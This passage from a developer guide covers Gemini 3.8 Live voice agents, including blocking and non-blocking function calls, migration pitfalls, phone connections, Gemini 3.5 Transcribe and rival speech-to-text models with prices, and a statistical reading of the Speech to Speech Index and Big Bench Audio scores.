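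Google Cloud says that the model may occasionally talk about a SILENT result even when the option is placed correctly, and suggests adding an explicit instruction not to. Several lookups at once can also make the agent ramble, because each result starts a new spoken turn under WHEN_IDLE. To prevent this, the software can wait and send all the results together, or mark every result except the last as SILENT.

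The model sometimes requests the same function again before it has received the first result, especially if the caller says "hello?" during the silence. Google Cloud advises ignoring the duplicate request while the function is still running, if the task allows it. It also suggests sending the model a text message telling it to say a sentence such as "I'm looking up your order now, please wait." This fills the silence and makes another request less likely.

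#### When the agent must wait for the result

Google Cloud recommends blocking functions for payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse. If a refund function is non-blocking, the model could tell the caller that the money is on its way before the shop's system rejects the request. A blocking function prevents this by making the model wait for the result.

But if the caller says anything while a blocking function is running, the server cancels the function call. For example, if a caller hears four seconds of silence during a refund and asks "Are you there?", the model will treat the refund as cancelled, even if the shop has already paid it. The agent should warn the caller of a short wait before it starts a blocking function, and the shop's software needs the same protection against paying twice.

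Extended Thinking supports only non-blocking functions and none of the scheduling options. Google Cloud reports that sending one of the options closes the session with error 1007. A developer using the model for refunds can't make it wait for the result, so it is safer to have the shop's system confirm the payment, which keeps the agent from announcing a refund too early. The function could record a refund request and return "request received", and the shop's system could confirm the payment by text message. For simple refunds, Gemini 3.8 Live with a blocking function is easier.

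Other restrictions affect which functions an agent can use:

- Google Cloud doesn't allow search tools and custom functions in the same session. Google's April guide to the Gemini API, however, shows Google Search and a custom function together on the March model. On Google Cloud, a developer who needs both could put a web search inside a custom function.
- Google's software library doesn't automatically run tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The developer has to run them or use Google's Agent Development Kit, which does it automatically.
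- Google's best-practices guide says that the model performs best on tasks with single function calls. A shop could therefore combine the order, payment and delivery lookups into one function that returns all three.

### What breaks when moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live

An agent written for the March model may need little more than a new model name to connect to Gemini 3.8 Live. The harder problems appear during conversations, because the new models handle function calls and turns differently.

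| Old code or habit | What has changed | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The settings include a thinking level | Gemini 3.8 Live doesn't support one, and Extended Thinking doesn't support "minimal" | Probably an error when the session starts |
| The agent relies on the model to wait for functions | Functions are non-blocking by default | The agent talks before the result arrives, and may announce an outcome that it doesn't know |
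| The agent expects one reply per function call | The model can speak both before and after the result | The agent seems to answer twice |
| The software hangs up when a turn ends | Extended Thinking may still be working | The call ends after "Let me check that" |
| The software sends scheduling options to every model | Extended Thinking doesn't accept them | The session closes with error 1007 |
| A test expects a reply to everything | Gemini 3.8 Live can choose to stay silent | The test times out |

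The change in the second row is the most dangerous because nothing crashes. The March model always waited for a function's result, so an agent could issue refunds safely without any extra setting. On Gemini 3.8 Live, the same code makes the refund function non-blocking. Before switching, a developer should go through every function that changes something and mark it as blocking.

Developers have already had double answers with an older model. In *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, a thread on LiveKit's forum, a developer asked why an agent spoke again after updating a customer's profile. A reply explained that Gemini 2.5 handled such calls asynchronously and suggested switching to the March model, which waited for the result. Developers who took that advice could see the problem return on the 3.8 models. On Gemini 3.8 Live, they can fix it by making the function blocking or by sending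 its result as SILENT.

At launch, the March model accepted client content only at the start of a session. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API plugin*, in a June version, described the model rejecting later updates with error 1007. Agents therefore couldn't change their instructions partway through a call, for example when a sales agent handed the caller to a returns agent. Google now documents updates throughout the session for all three models, so developers can remove workarounds such as starting a new session for each handoff.

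### Staying silent and responding to tone

The March model lacked two Gemini 2.5 features: proactive audio, which let the model decide not to answer, and affective dialog, which adapted the model's manner to the caller's tone. The 3.8 generation clearly brings back only proactive audio.

Google Cloud says Gemini 3.8 Live includes proactive audio, with no setting required. Developers can use the system instruction to tell the model when to speak. In Google Cloud's example, an Italian cooking assistant stays quiet while two people discuss French food and joins in when one of them asks how to make pizza. A shop could tell its agent to ignore conversations in the caller's kitchen. The model may also ignore a real question, and the caller could mistake its silence for a failed connection. The software can reduce that risk by having the agent ask "Are you still there?" when neither side has spoken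 for several seconds.

Google Cloud says its instructions for affective dialog don't apply to Gemini 3.8 Live, which rules out using that setting. The model may still respond to tone because it processes audio directly. Google's Gemini API guide describes the affective dialog setting without specifying which models accept it, and neither guide makes clear whether Extended Thinking does. An agent for angry or upset callers should therefore have written instructions on how to respond to them. Developers can test those instructions by saying the same words calmly and angrily and comparing the replies.

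### Connecting phones and browsers

A direct WebSocket connection works well when the developer's server already has clean audio and a reliable link to Google. It is less suitable for a customer on a weak mobile signal, because WebSockets deliver data strictly in order and one lost packet delays all the audio after it. WebRTC, the technology that browsers use for video calls, can skip a lost packet and continue the audio. Telephone systems usually connect through a standard called SIP.

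According to Google's instructions for coding assistants as of June, the Live API supported only WebSockets, and developers who wanted WebRTC were referred to partner platforms such as LiveKit. Pipecat, an open-source toolkit from Daily, has its own component for the Live API that supports transcription and function calls. Such a platform sits between the caller and Google and can handle much of the audio work, including turn-taking and echo. For a shop that wants to answer ordinary phone calls, using one will usually save more work than it adds.

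Developers can use the 3.8 models in LiveKit through its hosted service or its plugin. The hosted service needs no Google key and is billed by LiveKit, while the plugin uses the developer's own Google account. The hosted service has a dedicated European endpoint for Gemini 3.8 Live but not for Extended Thinking, which may determine the choice for a business that has to keep its data in Europe.

A platform can also hide which settings are in use. LiveKit's plugin defaults to a Gemini 2.5 model if the developer doesn't name one, and since 18 September Google has limited access to the 2.5 models to people who had already used them. The plugin's setting for blocking or non-blocking functions applies to every function in a session, so a developer can't make refunds blocking and order lookups non-blocking. Using Gemini 3.8 Live through Google Cloud requires at least version 1.8.5 of the plugin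 in Python or 1.9.2 in Node.js.

A new Google model can also remain partly incompatible with a platform for months. After the March model came out, developers reported in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live not working with LiveKit Agents 1.5.1* that agents failed on their first reply. LiveKit's chief technology officer said that Google's team confirmed a temporary limitation in the model. LiveKit still listed the affected feature as incompatible in June, over two months after the release. LiveKit's current plugin versions work with the model.

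The same limitation may have affected phone calls. In *Gemini3.1 live preview model drops mid conversation for odd seconds*, a developer reported that the agent went silent partway through outbound calls in Arabic. Someone replied that the cause was the model's inability to accept changes during a session, and recommended a different model. This explanation matched a warning in LiveKit's code and the developer's error logs, but the reply didn't include a controlled test.

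Changing the connection doesn't necessarily fix an unreliable agent. Hu, in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, reported stalled turns and inconsistent function calls on the March model and planned to try WebRTC. But another post there described three weeks spent exploring WebRTC through LiveKit to fix disconnections and poor transcripts on Gemini 2.5, before moving to the newer model finally helped. Before rebuilding the connection, a developer can record the audio as it reaches the server and send the recording to the model over a reliable link. If the agent still stalls, the caller's connection is probably not the cause.

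A user in the same thread had spent three hours on error 1011, which appeared in a Python app as a "keepalive ping timeout". The app's WebSocket library raises this error when it sends a regular check that the connection is alive and gets no reply in time. Google Cloud warns against blocking the loop that handles messages during function calls, and the same mistake is one possible cause here. If code in that loop waits for a microphone or database, it can keep the library from reading a reply that has already arrived. Using WebRTC between the caller and the shop's server would not fix that problem.

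## Transcribing speech with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which Google released on 26 August 2026, turns speech into text and doesn't reply to the speaker. A shop could use it to transcribe recorded calls or caption a livestream, or use it as the first stage of a cascade.

The model comes in two forms. `gemini-3.5-transcribe` takes a finished recording and returns the full transcript. `gemini-3.5-transcribe-live` takes streaming audio through the Live API and returns text while the person is still speaking. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), both derive from the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro. They take up to 96,000 tokens of audio and text and return up to 32,000 tokens of text.

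An hour of audio is 90,000 tokens at 25 tokens a second, the rate Google gives for other audio models. That nearly fills the input limit, which is probably why recordings are limited to an hour. The other limits in this table come from *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, the model's page in Google's Gemini API documentation.

| | Recordings | Live streams |
|---|---|---|
| Longest audio | 1 hour, or 30 minutes with speaker labels or word timestamps | 10 minutes per session |
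| Language detection | Automatic, over 85 languages | Automatic, over 85 languages |
| Custom vocabulary | Up to 1,000 terms | Up to 1,000 terms |
| Removal of filler words | Yes | Yes |
| Speaker labels | Up to 8 speakers | No |
| Timestamps for each word | Yes | No |

Google's changelog lists both forms as generally available, but Google's launch post, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, called them a public preview. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* also labels them a preview and lists a limit of 15 minutes per recording.

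### Languages, names and speakers

The model can transcribe a speaker who changes language mid-sentence. If the developer already knows the language, naming it improves accuracy. Google Cloud marks only 23 of the 85 languages as supported, counting British and American English as one. It lists the rest, including Czech, Norwegian and Thai, as experimental, and does not list Welsh.

Custom vocabulary is a list of terms the model should expect, such as the names of a shop's sofas. *Audio transcription*, Google's guide to transcribing recordings, says that up to 100 terms usually works best and advises leaving out everyday words. Google's model page says the list can't be combined with speaker labels or word timestamps, but the guide's sample code combines all three. A developer who needs the combination should test it on a recording full of product names before relying on it.

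Speaker labels mark each stretch of speech as `spk_1`, `spk_2` and so on. Google calls the labels experimental for three or more speakers, which matters more for meetings than for phone calls. If the phone system records the caller and the agent on separate tracks, the shop can transcribe each track separately without labels, but it then has to send twice as much audio. Google also warns that word timestamps can make the transcript less accurate.

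On a live stream, the server sends interim text, which may change, while the person is speaking and final text when they pause. Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API* recommends the interim text for captions. Software that acts on the words, for example by looking up an order, should wait for the final text. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the first and final text from other companies' models. Most were equally accurate in both, but Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime got 9.6% of words wrong in its first text and 5.3% in its final text.

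### How a better transcript can get a worse score

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the transcript with what the person actually said, then counts the wrong words (*S*), the missing words (*D*) and the added words (*I*). With *N* words spoken,

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose a customer says, "Um, I need, uh, two chairs, no, sorry, three chairs by Friday." That is 12 words.

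| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Um I need uh two chairs no sorry three chairs by Friday | None | 0% |
| Um I need uh two chairs no sorry three chairs by this Friday | 1 added | 8.3% |
| Um I need uh two chairs no sorry thirty chairs by Friday | 1 wrong | 8.3% |
| I need three chairs by Friday | 6 missing | 50% |

The last transcript has by far the worst score but is the easiest to use. The third has a much better score, but anyone acting on it would send the customer thirty chairs. The second has the same score as the third, but its extra word is harmless.

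Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has a default verbatim mode, which keeps every "um" and false start, and a smart transcription mode, which removes fillers, applies the speaker's corrections and formats lists, dates and amounts. A scoring program that ignores "um" and "uh" would still give the tidy transcript a 40% error rate, because 4 words out of 10 are missing. One that treats "3" and "three" as different words would also count the formatting as an error.

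A verbatim transcript is necessary when how someone said something may matter later. Suppose a shop's employee tells a caller, "Your refund is fifty, sorry, fifteen pounds." Smart transcription could keep only the "fifteen". If the caller later complains that they were promised fifty pounds, the shop can't tell from that transcript how the misunderstanding arose. Courts and speech researchers also need the exact words. Smart transcription can't produce speaker labels or word timestamps either, so a shop that wants a readable, labelled transcript should make a verbatim one first and have a text model tidy a copy.

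### Google's results and independent tests

Google reported at launch that the model got 2.6% of words wrong on recordings and 4.0% on live streams, using figures from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* still listed 2.6% for recordings on 24 November.

Three sets of recordings make up that score. Artificial Analysis (2026) described them in February:

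- AA-AgentTalk has 469 samples, including speech to voice agents, and counts for half the score. The firm keeps it private, so developers can't easily train their models on it.
- VoxPopuli has 628 clips from parliamentary proceedings and counts for a quarter.
- Earnings22 counts for the last quarter and consists of only six company earnings calls, each 14 to 22 minutes long.

A shop's calls probably resemble the first set most closely, though a bad phone line could make them harder.

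Google also reported word error rates of 5.04% on recordings and 5.50% on live streams for FLEURS, a public test in many languages. It averaged these over "a set of top languages and locales" that the launch post doesn't name. The choice of languages can change such an average a lot. On the same test, Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2* gives an error rate of 3.4% over its top 25 languages, while the company reported 5.2% over 60.

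*Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (2026), from the dictation app maker Superwhisper, reports a less flattering average error rate of 8.2% over eight datasets. The model got 4.0% of words wrong on LibriSpeech Other, which consists of read audiobooks, and 10.7% on recorded meetings. On earnings calls it got 8.8% wrong without a custom vocabulary and 15.8% with one. The two runs may have used different clips, so the vocabulary may not have caused the extra errors. Still, developers should measure errors over the whole transcript with and without a custom vocabulary, instead of checking only whether the listed names come out right.

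The speed results appear to differ even more. Artificial Analysis measured the model at 102.5 times real time, or about 35 seconds for an hour of audio, while Superwhisper measured between 1.2 and 11 times. Clip length probably explains the gap. Superwhisper's typical wait was 2.34 seconds, and if most of that is a fixed delay, a three-second clip will always look slow. That wait matters to someone dictating a short message, while the speed on long audio matters more to someone processing a month of calls.

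For live streams, the relevant delay is the time between the end of speech and the final transcript. Google says Artificial Analysis measured a 70% improvement over Google's previous transcription model, Chirp 3, and promises a delay of under a second.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta

Twelve entries on Artificial Analysis' November 2026 list had lower error rates on recordings than Google's model. The table shows some of the main ones, with speed and price converted to one hour of audio.

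| Model | Word error rate | Time for one hour | Price for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.9% | 64 seconds | $0.20 |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | 11 seconds | $0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% | 35 seconds | $0.30 |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 3.3% | 57 seconds | $0.27 |
| Google Chirp 3 | 4.3% | 117 seconds | $0.96 |

At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech has 9,000 words. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 would get about 180 of them wrong and Google's model about 234. For most recorded calls, MAI-Transcribe-2 looks like the better choice on accuracy, speed and price. Google's model still makes sense for a language outside the 60 that Microsoft's model supports, or for a business that already sends its audio to Google and doesn't want to add another supplier.

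On 3 September, Microsoft AI said in *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) that the model was five times faster than Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, citing Artificial Analysis. In the November figures, it was 3.3 times faster. The gap may have narrowed partly because companies speed up their services after launch. Microsoft also claimed that its model was ten times faster than GPT Transcribe, which fits the speed of 34 times real time reported in The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*. By November, GPT Transcribe ran at 63.6 times real time, and Microsoft's model was only about five times faster.

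OpenAI also sells GPT-Live-Transcribe for live streams. OpenAI's models accept a free-form description of the recording as well as a list of terms. *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, OpenAI's announcement, reports that such a description raised the live model's "semantic accuracy" from 38.5% to 44.6% on the company's own test. It also reports error rates for the live model of 19.70% on Common Voice in 22 languages and 9.60% on real-world recordings in nine. The gap between either rate and Google's 4.0% would mostly reflect differences between the tests.

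Meta released Muse Voice Transcribe on 1 September. 9to5Mac reported that it transcribes speech live and can tell more than 20 speakers apart. The live version of Google's model does not label speakers. Meta's model adjusts how long it waits before finalizing each word, so it can transcribe easy speech quickly and take longer over a difficult name. Meta trained it on more than 70 languages but had validated only 25 at launch.

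Meta said its model ranked first on Artificial Analysis' streaming leaderboard on the day of release. By 3 December, Microsoft was claiming first place for its own streaming model, with an error rate of 2.5%. Microsoft's model lacks speaker labels, word timestamps and custom vocabulary, so a shop with unusual product names should test it against Google's and Meta's models on its own calls.

### What an hour of audio costs

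Google charges for the recorded form by the token. Vercel's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* lists $2 per million tokens of input and $12 per million of output. For an hour of continuous speech, assuming 25 audio tokens a second and four text tokens for every three words:

- Input: 3,600 seconds × 25 = 90,000 tokens, or $0.18.
- Output: 9,000 words ≈ 12,000 tokens, or $0.14.

The total is about $0.32, close to the $0.30 that Artificial Analysis reports. A recording with long silences costs less because it produces less text. LLM Reference lists a higher input price of $2.50, which would raise the total for the hour to about $0.37.

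The live version costs more. CloudPrice's *Gemini 3.5 Live Transcribe Live* lists output at $21 per million tokens, the same as Google charges for its live translation model. If the input price also matches that model's $3.50 per million, an hour of live transcription would cost about $0.57.

OpenAI's live model costs $0.017 a minute, or $1.02 an hour, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe*. Microsoft charges $0.54 an hour for its streaming model. Van Weelie (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* that Muse Voice Transcribe starts at $0.18. Microsoft's prices are limited-time offers, and the $0.10 price for recordings lasts only until the end of 2026. The previous version, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, cost $0.36 an hour on the November list, so anyone budgeting for 2027 may want to ask Microsoft about the regular price.

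### When the Live API's own transcripts are enough

The Live API can transcribe both sides of a conversation, so an agent built on Gemini 3.8 Live doesn't need a second model just to keep a log. The built-in transcripts should be enough for routine calls.

For complaints, transcribing a recording of the call is better than using the built-in transcript, which can include words the caller never heard because they interrupted the reply. A recording made on the phone line contains only the part of the reply that was played. The shop can also add speaker labels or a custom vocabulary. At $0.30 an hour, a five-minute call costs 2.5 cents to transcribe, so the shop could transcribe every call or only the disputed ones.

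Running Transcribe Live alongside the conversation is harder to justify. It adds a second connection, which needs a new session every ten minutes, and roughly doubles the audio sent to Google. The main reason to use it is to show the caller's words on a screen as they speak. In *Gemini Live Flash 3.1 API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that the built-in transcript of the user no longer arrived word by word on the March model. The developer's app used those updates to tell whether someone was still talking, so it began to cut people off. Developers moving to the 3.8 models should check when the built-in transcript arrives before using it for captions. An app can detect speech with its own voice activity detector.

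### Invented words, timeouts and silent sessions

Google DeepMind's model card warns of hallucinations, which in a transcript are words that nobody said. They are hard to spot because they can read as smoothly as the rest. An invented ten-word sentence in an hour of speech also adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the word error rate, even if it is a promise of a refund.

A simple test for invented words is to send the model recordings of hold music or an empty room, where any words in the transcript are wrong. For real calls, the software can request word timestamps and check for words where the recording is quiet. Timestamps can reduce accuracy, so it makes sense to get them from a second run and keep the first transcript. The second run may not repeat the invented words, but then the difference between the two transcripts is a reason to listen to the recording.

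A second company's model is a stronger check because it is less likely to make the same mistake. Using MAI-Transcribe-2 for this adds ten cents an hour at the current price. People then need to listen only to the passages where the transcripts disagree about a name, a number or a whole phrase. Order numbers are easier to check because the shop can look them up in its database.

The model card also mentions occasional slowness and timeouts. Software that transcribes recordings can set a time limit, retry after a pause and flag any file that keeps failing. Google Cloud charges only for successful requests.

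Live sessions can fail without an error. In *Gemini-3.5-transcribe-live sessions stay connected but silently stop returning transcripts*, andrewwingert, a developer running two sessions at once, reported that one would stop returning text while its connection stayed open and kept accepting audio. Restarting that session fixed it immediately. A reply suggested that the app was reading the wrong field or sending sounds other than speech, but the developer had ruled out both. The cause remained unknown.

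Software can catch this by comparing the audio it sends with the messages it receives. Interim text should keep arriving while someone talks, so several seconds of clear speech without any message is a good reason to open a new session. If the software keeps the most recent audio, it can resend it to recover the missing words, though it may then have to delete a few duplicates.

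## Reading the Speech to Speech Quality Index and Big Bench Audio scores

Google's main test result for the September launch was Extended Thinking's score of 82.6 on Artificial Analysis' Speech to Speech Index, which some reports call the Speech to Speech Quality Index. Wheatley reported that this was a new high, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra and SpaceXAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) lists Astra's score at the time as 81.5. Two months later, Grok Voice 2.0, apparently the same model under a shorter name, had 81.3.

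In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed the 82.6 under Extended Thinking at its high thinking level, not under Gemini 3.8 Live as Blake's title implies. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 74.5. The leaderboard had no entry for Extended Thinking's low and medium levels, although low is the default on LiveKit's hosted service.

| Model | At launch | 16 November | Early December |
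|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (high) | | | 90.1 |
| Phonic 1 (high) | | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 4 Live (high) | | | 84.7 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 81.5 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | | 77.3 | 80.1 |
| Extended Thinking (high) | 82.6 | 82.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | | 74.5 | 76.0 |

Extended Thinking was fourth by mid-November. In early December, Artificial Analysis ranked it eighth, one place above Gemini 3.8 Live.

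Artificial Analysis ran the tests behind these scores, and Google chose which results to announce. Google's published evaluation document for the March model shows a similar division of work. Google ran ComplexFuncBench, a test of function calls, after converting the written prompts to audio. Artificial Analysis ran Big Bench Audio, and the data company Scale AI ran a third test.

### How the index is built

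The index averages four scores, each weighted 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the components, and the November leaderboard has the figures for both models. The last column shows how much each component adds to Extended Thinking's lead over Gemini 3.8 Live.

| Component | What it measures | Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
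| Big Bench Audio | Correct answers to spoken reasoning problems | 91.7 | 97.7 | +1.5 |
| τ-Voice | Simulated customer service calls resolved | 30.1 | 68.6 | +9.6 |
| Arena Score | How often people prefer the model after live calls | 82.9 | 75.0 | −2.0 |
| Task Success Rate | Live calls in which the model makes the right final function call | 93.2 | 89.1 | −1.0 |
| Index | Average of the four | 74.5 | 82.6 | +8.1 |

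The two Arena Scores are calculations, because the leaderboard shows only Elo ratings. An Elo rating, as in chess, comes from many comparisons between pairs. Artificial Analysis converts it into the percentage of votes the model should win against a rival rated 800:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

Gemini 3.8 Live had an Elo of 1,074 in November, which gives an Arena Score of 82.9. The index is then

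(91.7 + 30.1 + 82.9 + 93.2) / 4 = 74.5,

exactly as published.

For Extended Thinking, which has an Elo of 966, the same calculation gives 81.9 instead of 82.6. This is probably because the index uses the Elo a model had when it first qualified for publication, while the leaderboard shows its current Elo. An index of 82.6 requires an Arena Score of about 75.0, which corresponds to an Elo of about 990.

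Extended Thinking leads only because of its τ-Voice score. The cheaper model did better on the two components with human callers, although the four-point gap in task success could be chance. A shop that mostly answers simple questions about orders may have little use for the skill that puts Extended Thinking ahead.

The average also makes Gemini 3.8 Live look more consistent than it is. The model scored 74.5 on the index but resolved fewer than a third of the simulated service calls. Someone choosing a model to handle complicated returns should set a minimum τ-Voice score before comparing averages.

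### How secure was first place?

At launch, Extended Thinking led Astra by 1.1 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the Arena Score alone. A model qualifies for publication after 100 appearances in the Arena if the margin of error on its Elo is at most 75 points either way. At an Elo of 990, an error that large would move the Arena Score to about 66 or 82, and the index by about two points. The margin shrinks with more conversations. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the March model had a margin of about 30 points after more than 700 samples. But the index keeps the early Elo, so later conversations don't correct it.

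Extended Thinking's Elo fell to 966 in mid-November and 927 in early December. Astra's score was uncertain too, because its November τ-Voice result came from a single trial, while most other models had three. It is safer to call the two models level at launch than to call Google's better.

Changes to the index also make scores from different months hard to compare. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in June, it had three components: Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and Full Duplex Bench, which tests how well models handle pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and short responses such as "mm-hmm". OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, at its high setting, led with 77.2. In August, Artificial Analysis added the Arena Score and then replaced Full Duplex Bench with the Task Success Rate. By November, GPT-Realtime-2's index score was 73.6, although its scores on the three original tests still averaged 77.2.

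A model that talks over callers therefore no longer loses points directly in the index, though people may vote against it in the Arena. Artificial Analysis still publishes the Full Duplex Bench results separately. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1% and Extended Thinking 91.9%, compared with 74.3% for the March model at its high level. For a telephone agent, this may be the most noticeable improvement in the September release.

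Extended Thinking's index score fell from 82.6 to 79.1 between mid-November and early December, but this is weak evidence that the model itself got worse. A drop in its Task Success Rate from 89.1% to 86.0% accounts for 0.8 points of the fall. The rest probably comes from a new version of τ-Voice, a more recent Elo, or both. The December charts show τ-Voice 2.0, whose scores Artificial Analysis says are not comparable with the old ones, while the summary table still lists the old score of 68.6%. Working backwards from the index gives a new τ-Voice score of roughly 58% to 65%, depending on which Elo was used.

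### How written puzzles became Big Bench Audio

Big Bench Audio tests whether a model can reason when it hears the question and has to speak the answer. Artificial Analysis built it from Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult written problems for language models. It took 250 questions from each of four categories:

- Formal Fallacies: does the conclusion of an argument follow from its premises?
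- Navigate: does a series of steps and turns lead back to the starting point?
- Object Counting: how many things of a certain kind does someone have?
- Web of Lies: if each person says whether another one lies, does the last person tell the truth?

One Navigate question is whether a walker who follows these instructions returns to the starting point: "Take 10 steps. Turn around. Take 4 steps ..." The answer is yes, because the walker goes ten steps out and ten steps back. The final turn changes only the direction the walker faces.

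Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) reports that the firm chose categories that don't rely on pictures or on text that becomes ambiguous when read aloud, then generated the audio with 23 synthetic voices from leading text-to-speech models. To catch misreadings, the firm transcribed the recordings and counted the single-character changes between each transcript and the original text. People reviewed the doubtful cases.

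Grading also uses text. In the original method, OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the spoken answer, and a language model marked the transcript correct or incorrect by comparing it with the official answer. A transcription error could change the result, especially in Formal Fallacies, where the answers "valid" and "invalid" differ by one syllable.

The grading rules matter more for Extended Thinking, which can speak before it has finished reasoning. Under the 2024 instructions, the judge was to mark the first proposed answer if a reply contradicted itself. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the judge model and the grading software to recognise correct final answers more reliably in long replies, including those that discuss wrong alternatives first. This is fair for a test of reasoning, but a reply such as "No, you don't return... actually, yes, you do" could now get full marks. The 97.7%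 score therefore does not measure how often Extended Thinking corrected itself aloud.

Big Bench Audio leaves out much of what makes a telephone call difficult. Every question is a separate recording in a clear synthetic voice, so the score doesn't measure how the model handles traffic noise, a bad line or a caller who interrupts. The model doesn't have to remember an earlier question or look anything up. The questions are also short puzzles with one right answer, while a customer returning a damaged sofa may leave out relevant facts.

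A high score is less impressive than it looks for two other reasons. Three of the four categories have only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 37.5% even with every counting question wrong. The dataset is also public, so a model may have been trained on the questions or their written originals. Artificial Analysis keeps almost all of its Arena scenarios private to reduce this problem.

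The test was more informative when it was new. In December 2024, GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly in text but only 66% in speech. A cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a text-to-speech model lost very little accuracy, which was a strong argument for cascades. Native audio models have since closed that gap on these puzzles. In early December 2026, nine models scored higher than Extended Thinking, with Ming-3.0-audio-flash first at 99.8%. A perfect score would now raise Extended Thinking's index by only 0.6 points.

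### Is 97.7% better than 97.0%?

A score of 97.7% on 1,000 questions means 23 wrong answers. The March scores from The Decoder were 95.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its high level and 97.0% for Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime, or 41 and 30 wrong answers. On those figures, Google cut its errors by almost half and overtook the earlier leader.

The questions are a sample of the many similar puzzles someone could write, so another set of 1,000 would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is

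√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.977 × 0.023 / 1,000) = 0.0047,

or about 0.47 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, which gives a range of 96.8% to 98.6%. Step-Audio's 97.0% is inside it.

Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their scores, which combines the errors of both. For scores of 97.7% and 97.0%, it is 0.72 points, slightly more than the 0.7-point gap. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in three.

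This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. A better test would compare their answers question by question. The seven-question lead would be convincing only if at least 22 of Extended Thinking's 23 errors were on questions that Step-Audio also got wrong. Readers can't check this because the leaderboard doesn't give results for individual questions.

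The March scores are also out of date. The leaderboard now lists Step-Audio R1.1 at 97.6%, so Extended Thinking leads by a single question, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The March model's scores also rose, to 96.6% at its high level and from 70.5% to 71.3% at its minimal level. All three scores rose by six to eight questions, probably because of the new grading in May, and that rise is about as large as Extended Thinking's lead over Step-Audio's March score.

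The table compares Extended Thinking's 23 errors with the number made by each of the other models. The last column gives the chance that two equally good models would differ by at least as much, assuming their scores are independent.

| Compared with | Score | Wrong answers | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio R1.1, March figure | 97.0% | 30 | 33% |
| Step-Audio R1.1, current figure | 97.6% | 24 | 88% |
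| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high), March figure | 95.9% | 41 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high), current figure | 96.6% | 34 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 83 | Far below 1% |

The improvement over the March model at its high level looks uncertain with the current figure, which is the fairer comparison, though it looks real with the old one. Extended Thinking is clearly more accurate than Gemini 3.8 Live, which is clearly more accurate than the March model at its minimal level, where the March model got 287 questions wrong. Developers who used that model's default setting have the most accuracy to gain, even if they choose the cheaper of the two new models.

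### What the response times measure

Artificial Analysis measures the average time to first audio on the Big Bench Audio questions.

| Model | Correct answers | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live (high) | 98.3% | 0.39 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 1.18 seconds |
| Extended Thinking (high) | 97.7% | 1.35 seconds |
| Step-Audio R1.1 | 97.6% | 1.53 seconds |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 99.7% | 8.83 seconds |

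Extended Thinking made 60 fewer errors than Gemini 3.8 Live and started speaking only 0.17 seconds later. It also started in less than half the time the March model took at its high level. Blake mentions response cycles of under 500 milliseconds for the September models, but both took more than twice that long in these tests. The figures support Google's claim that Gemini 4 Live is over three times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Live.

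For Extended Thinking, though, the measured response time may end when the model starts a filler, and the leaderboard doesn't measure when the answer itself begins. The improvement over the March model could therefore come partly from a shorter wait for the answer and partly from filler replacing silence.

An average can also hide a few very slow replies. Suppose a model starts speaking after one second in nine calls out of ten and after 4.5 seconds in the tenth. Its average is 1.35 seconds, the same as Extended Thinking's, but one caller in ten waits more than three times that long. A developer should record the time for every reply and check the slowest tenth as well as the average.

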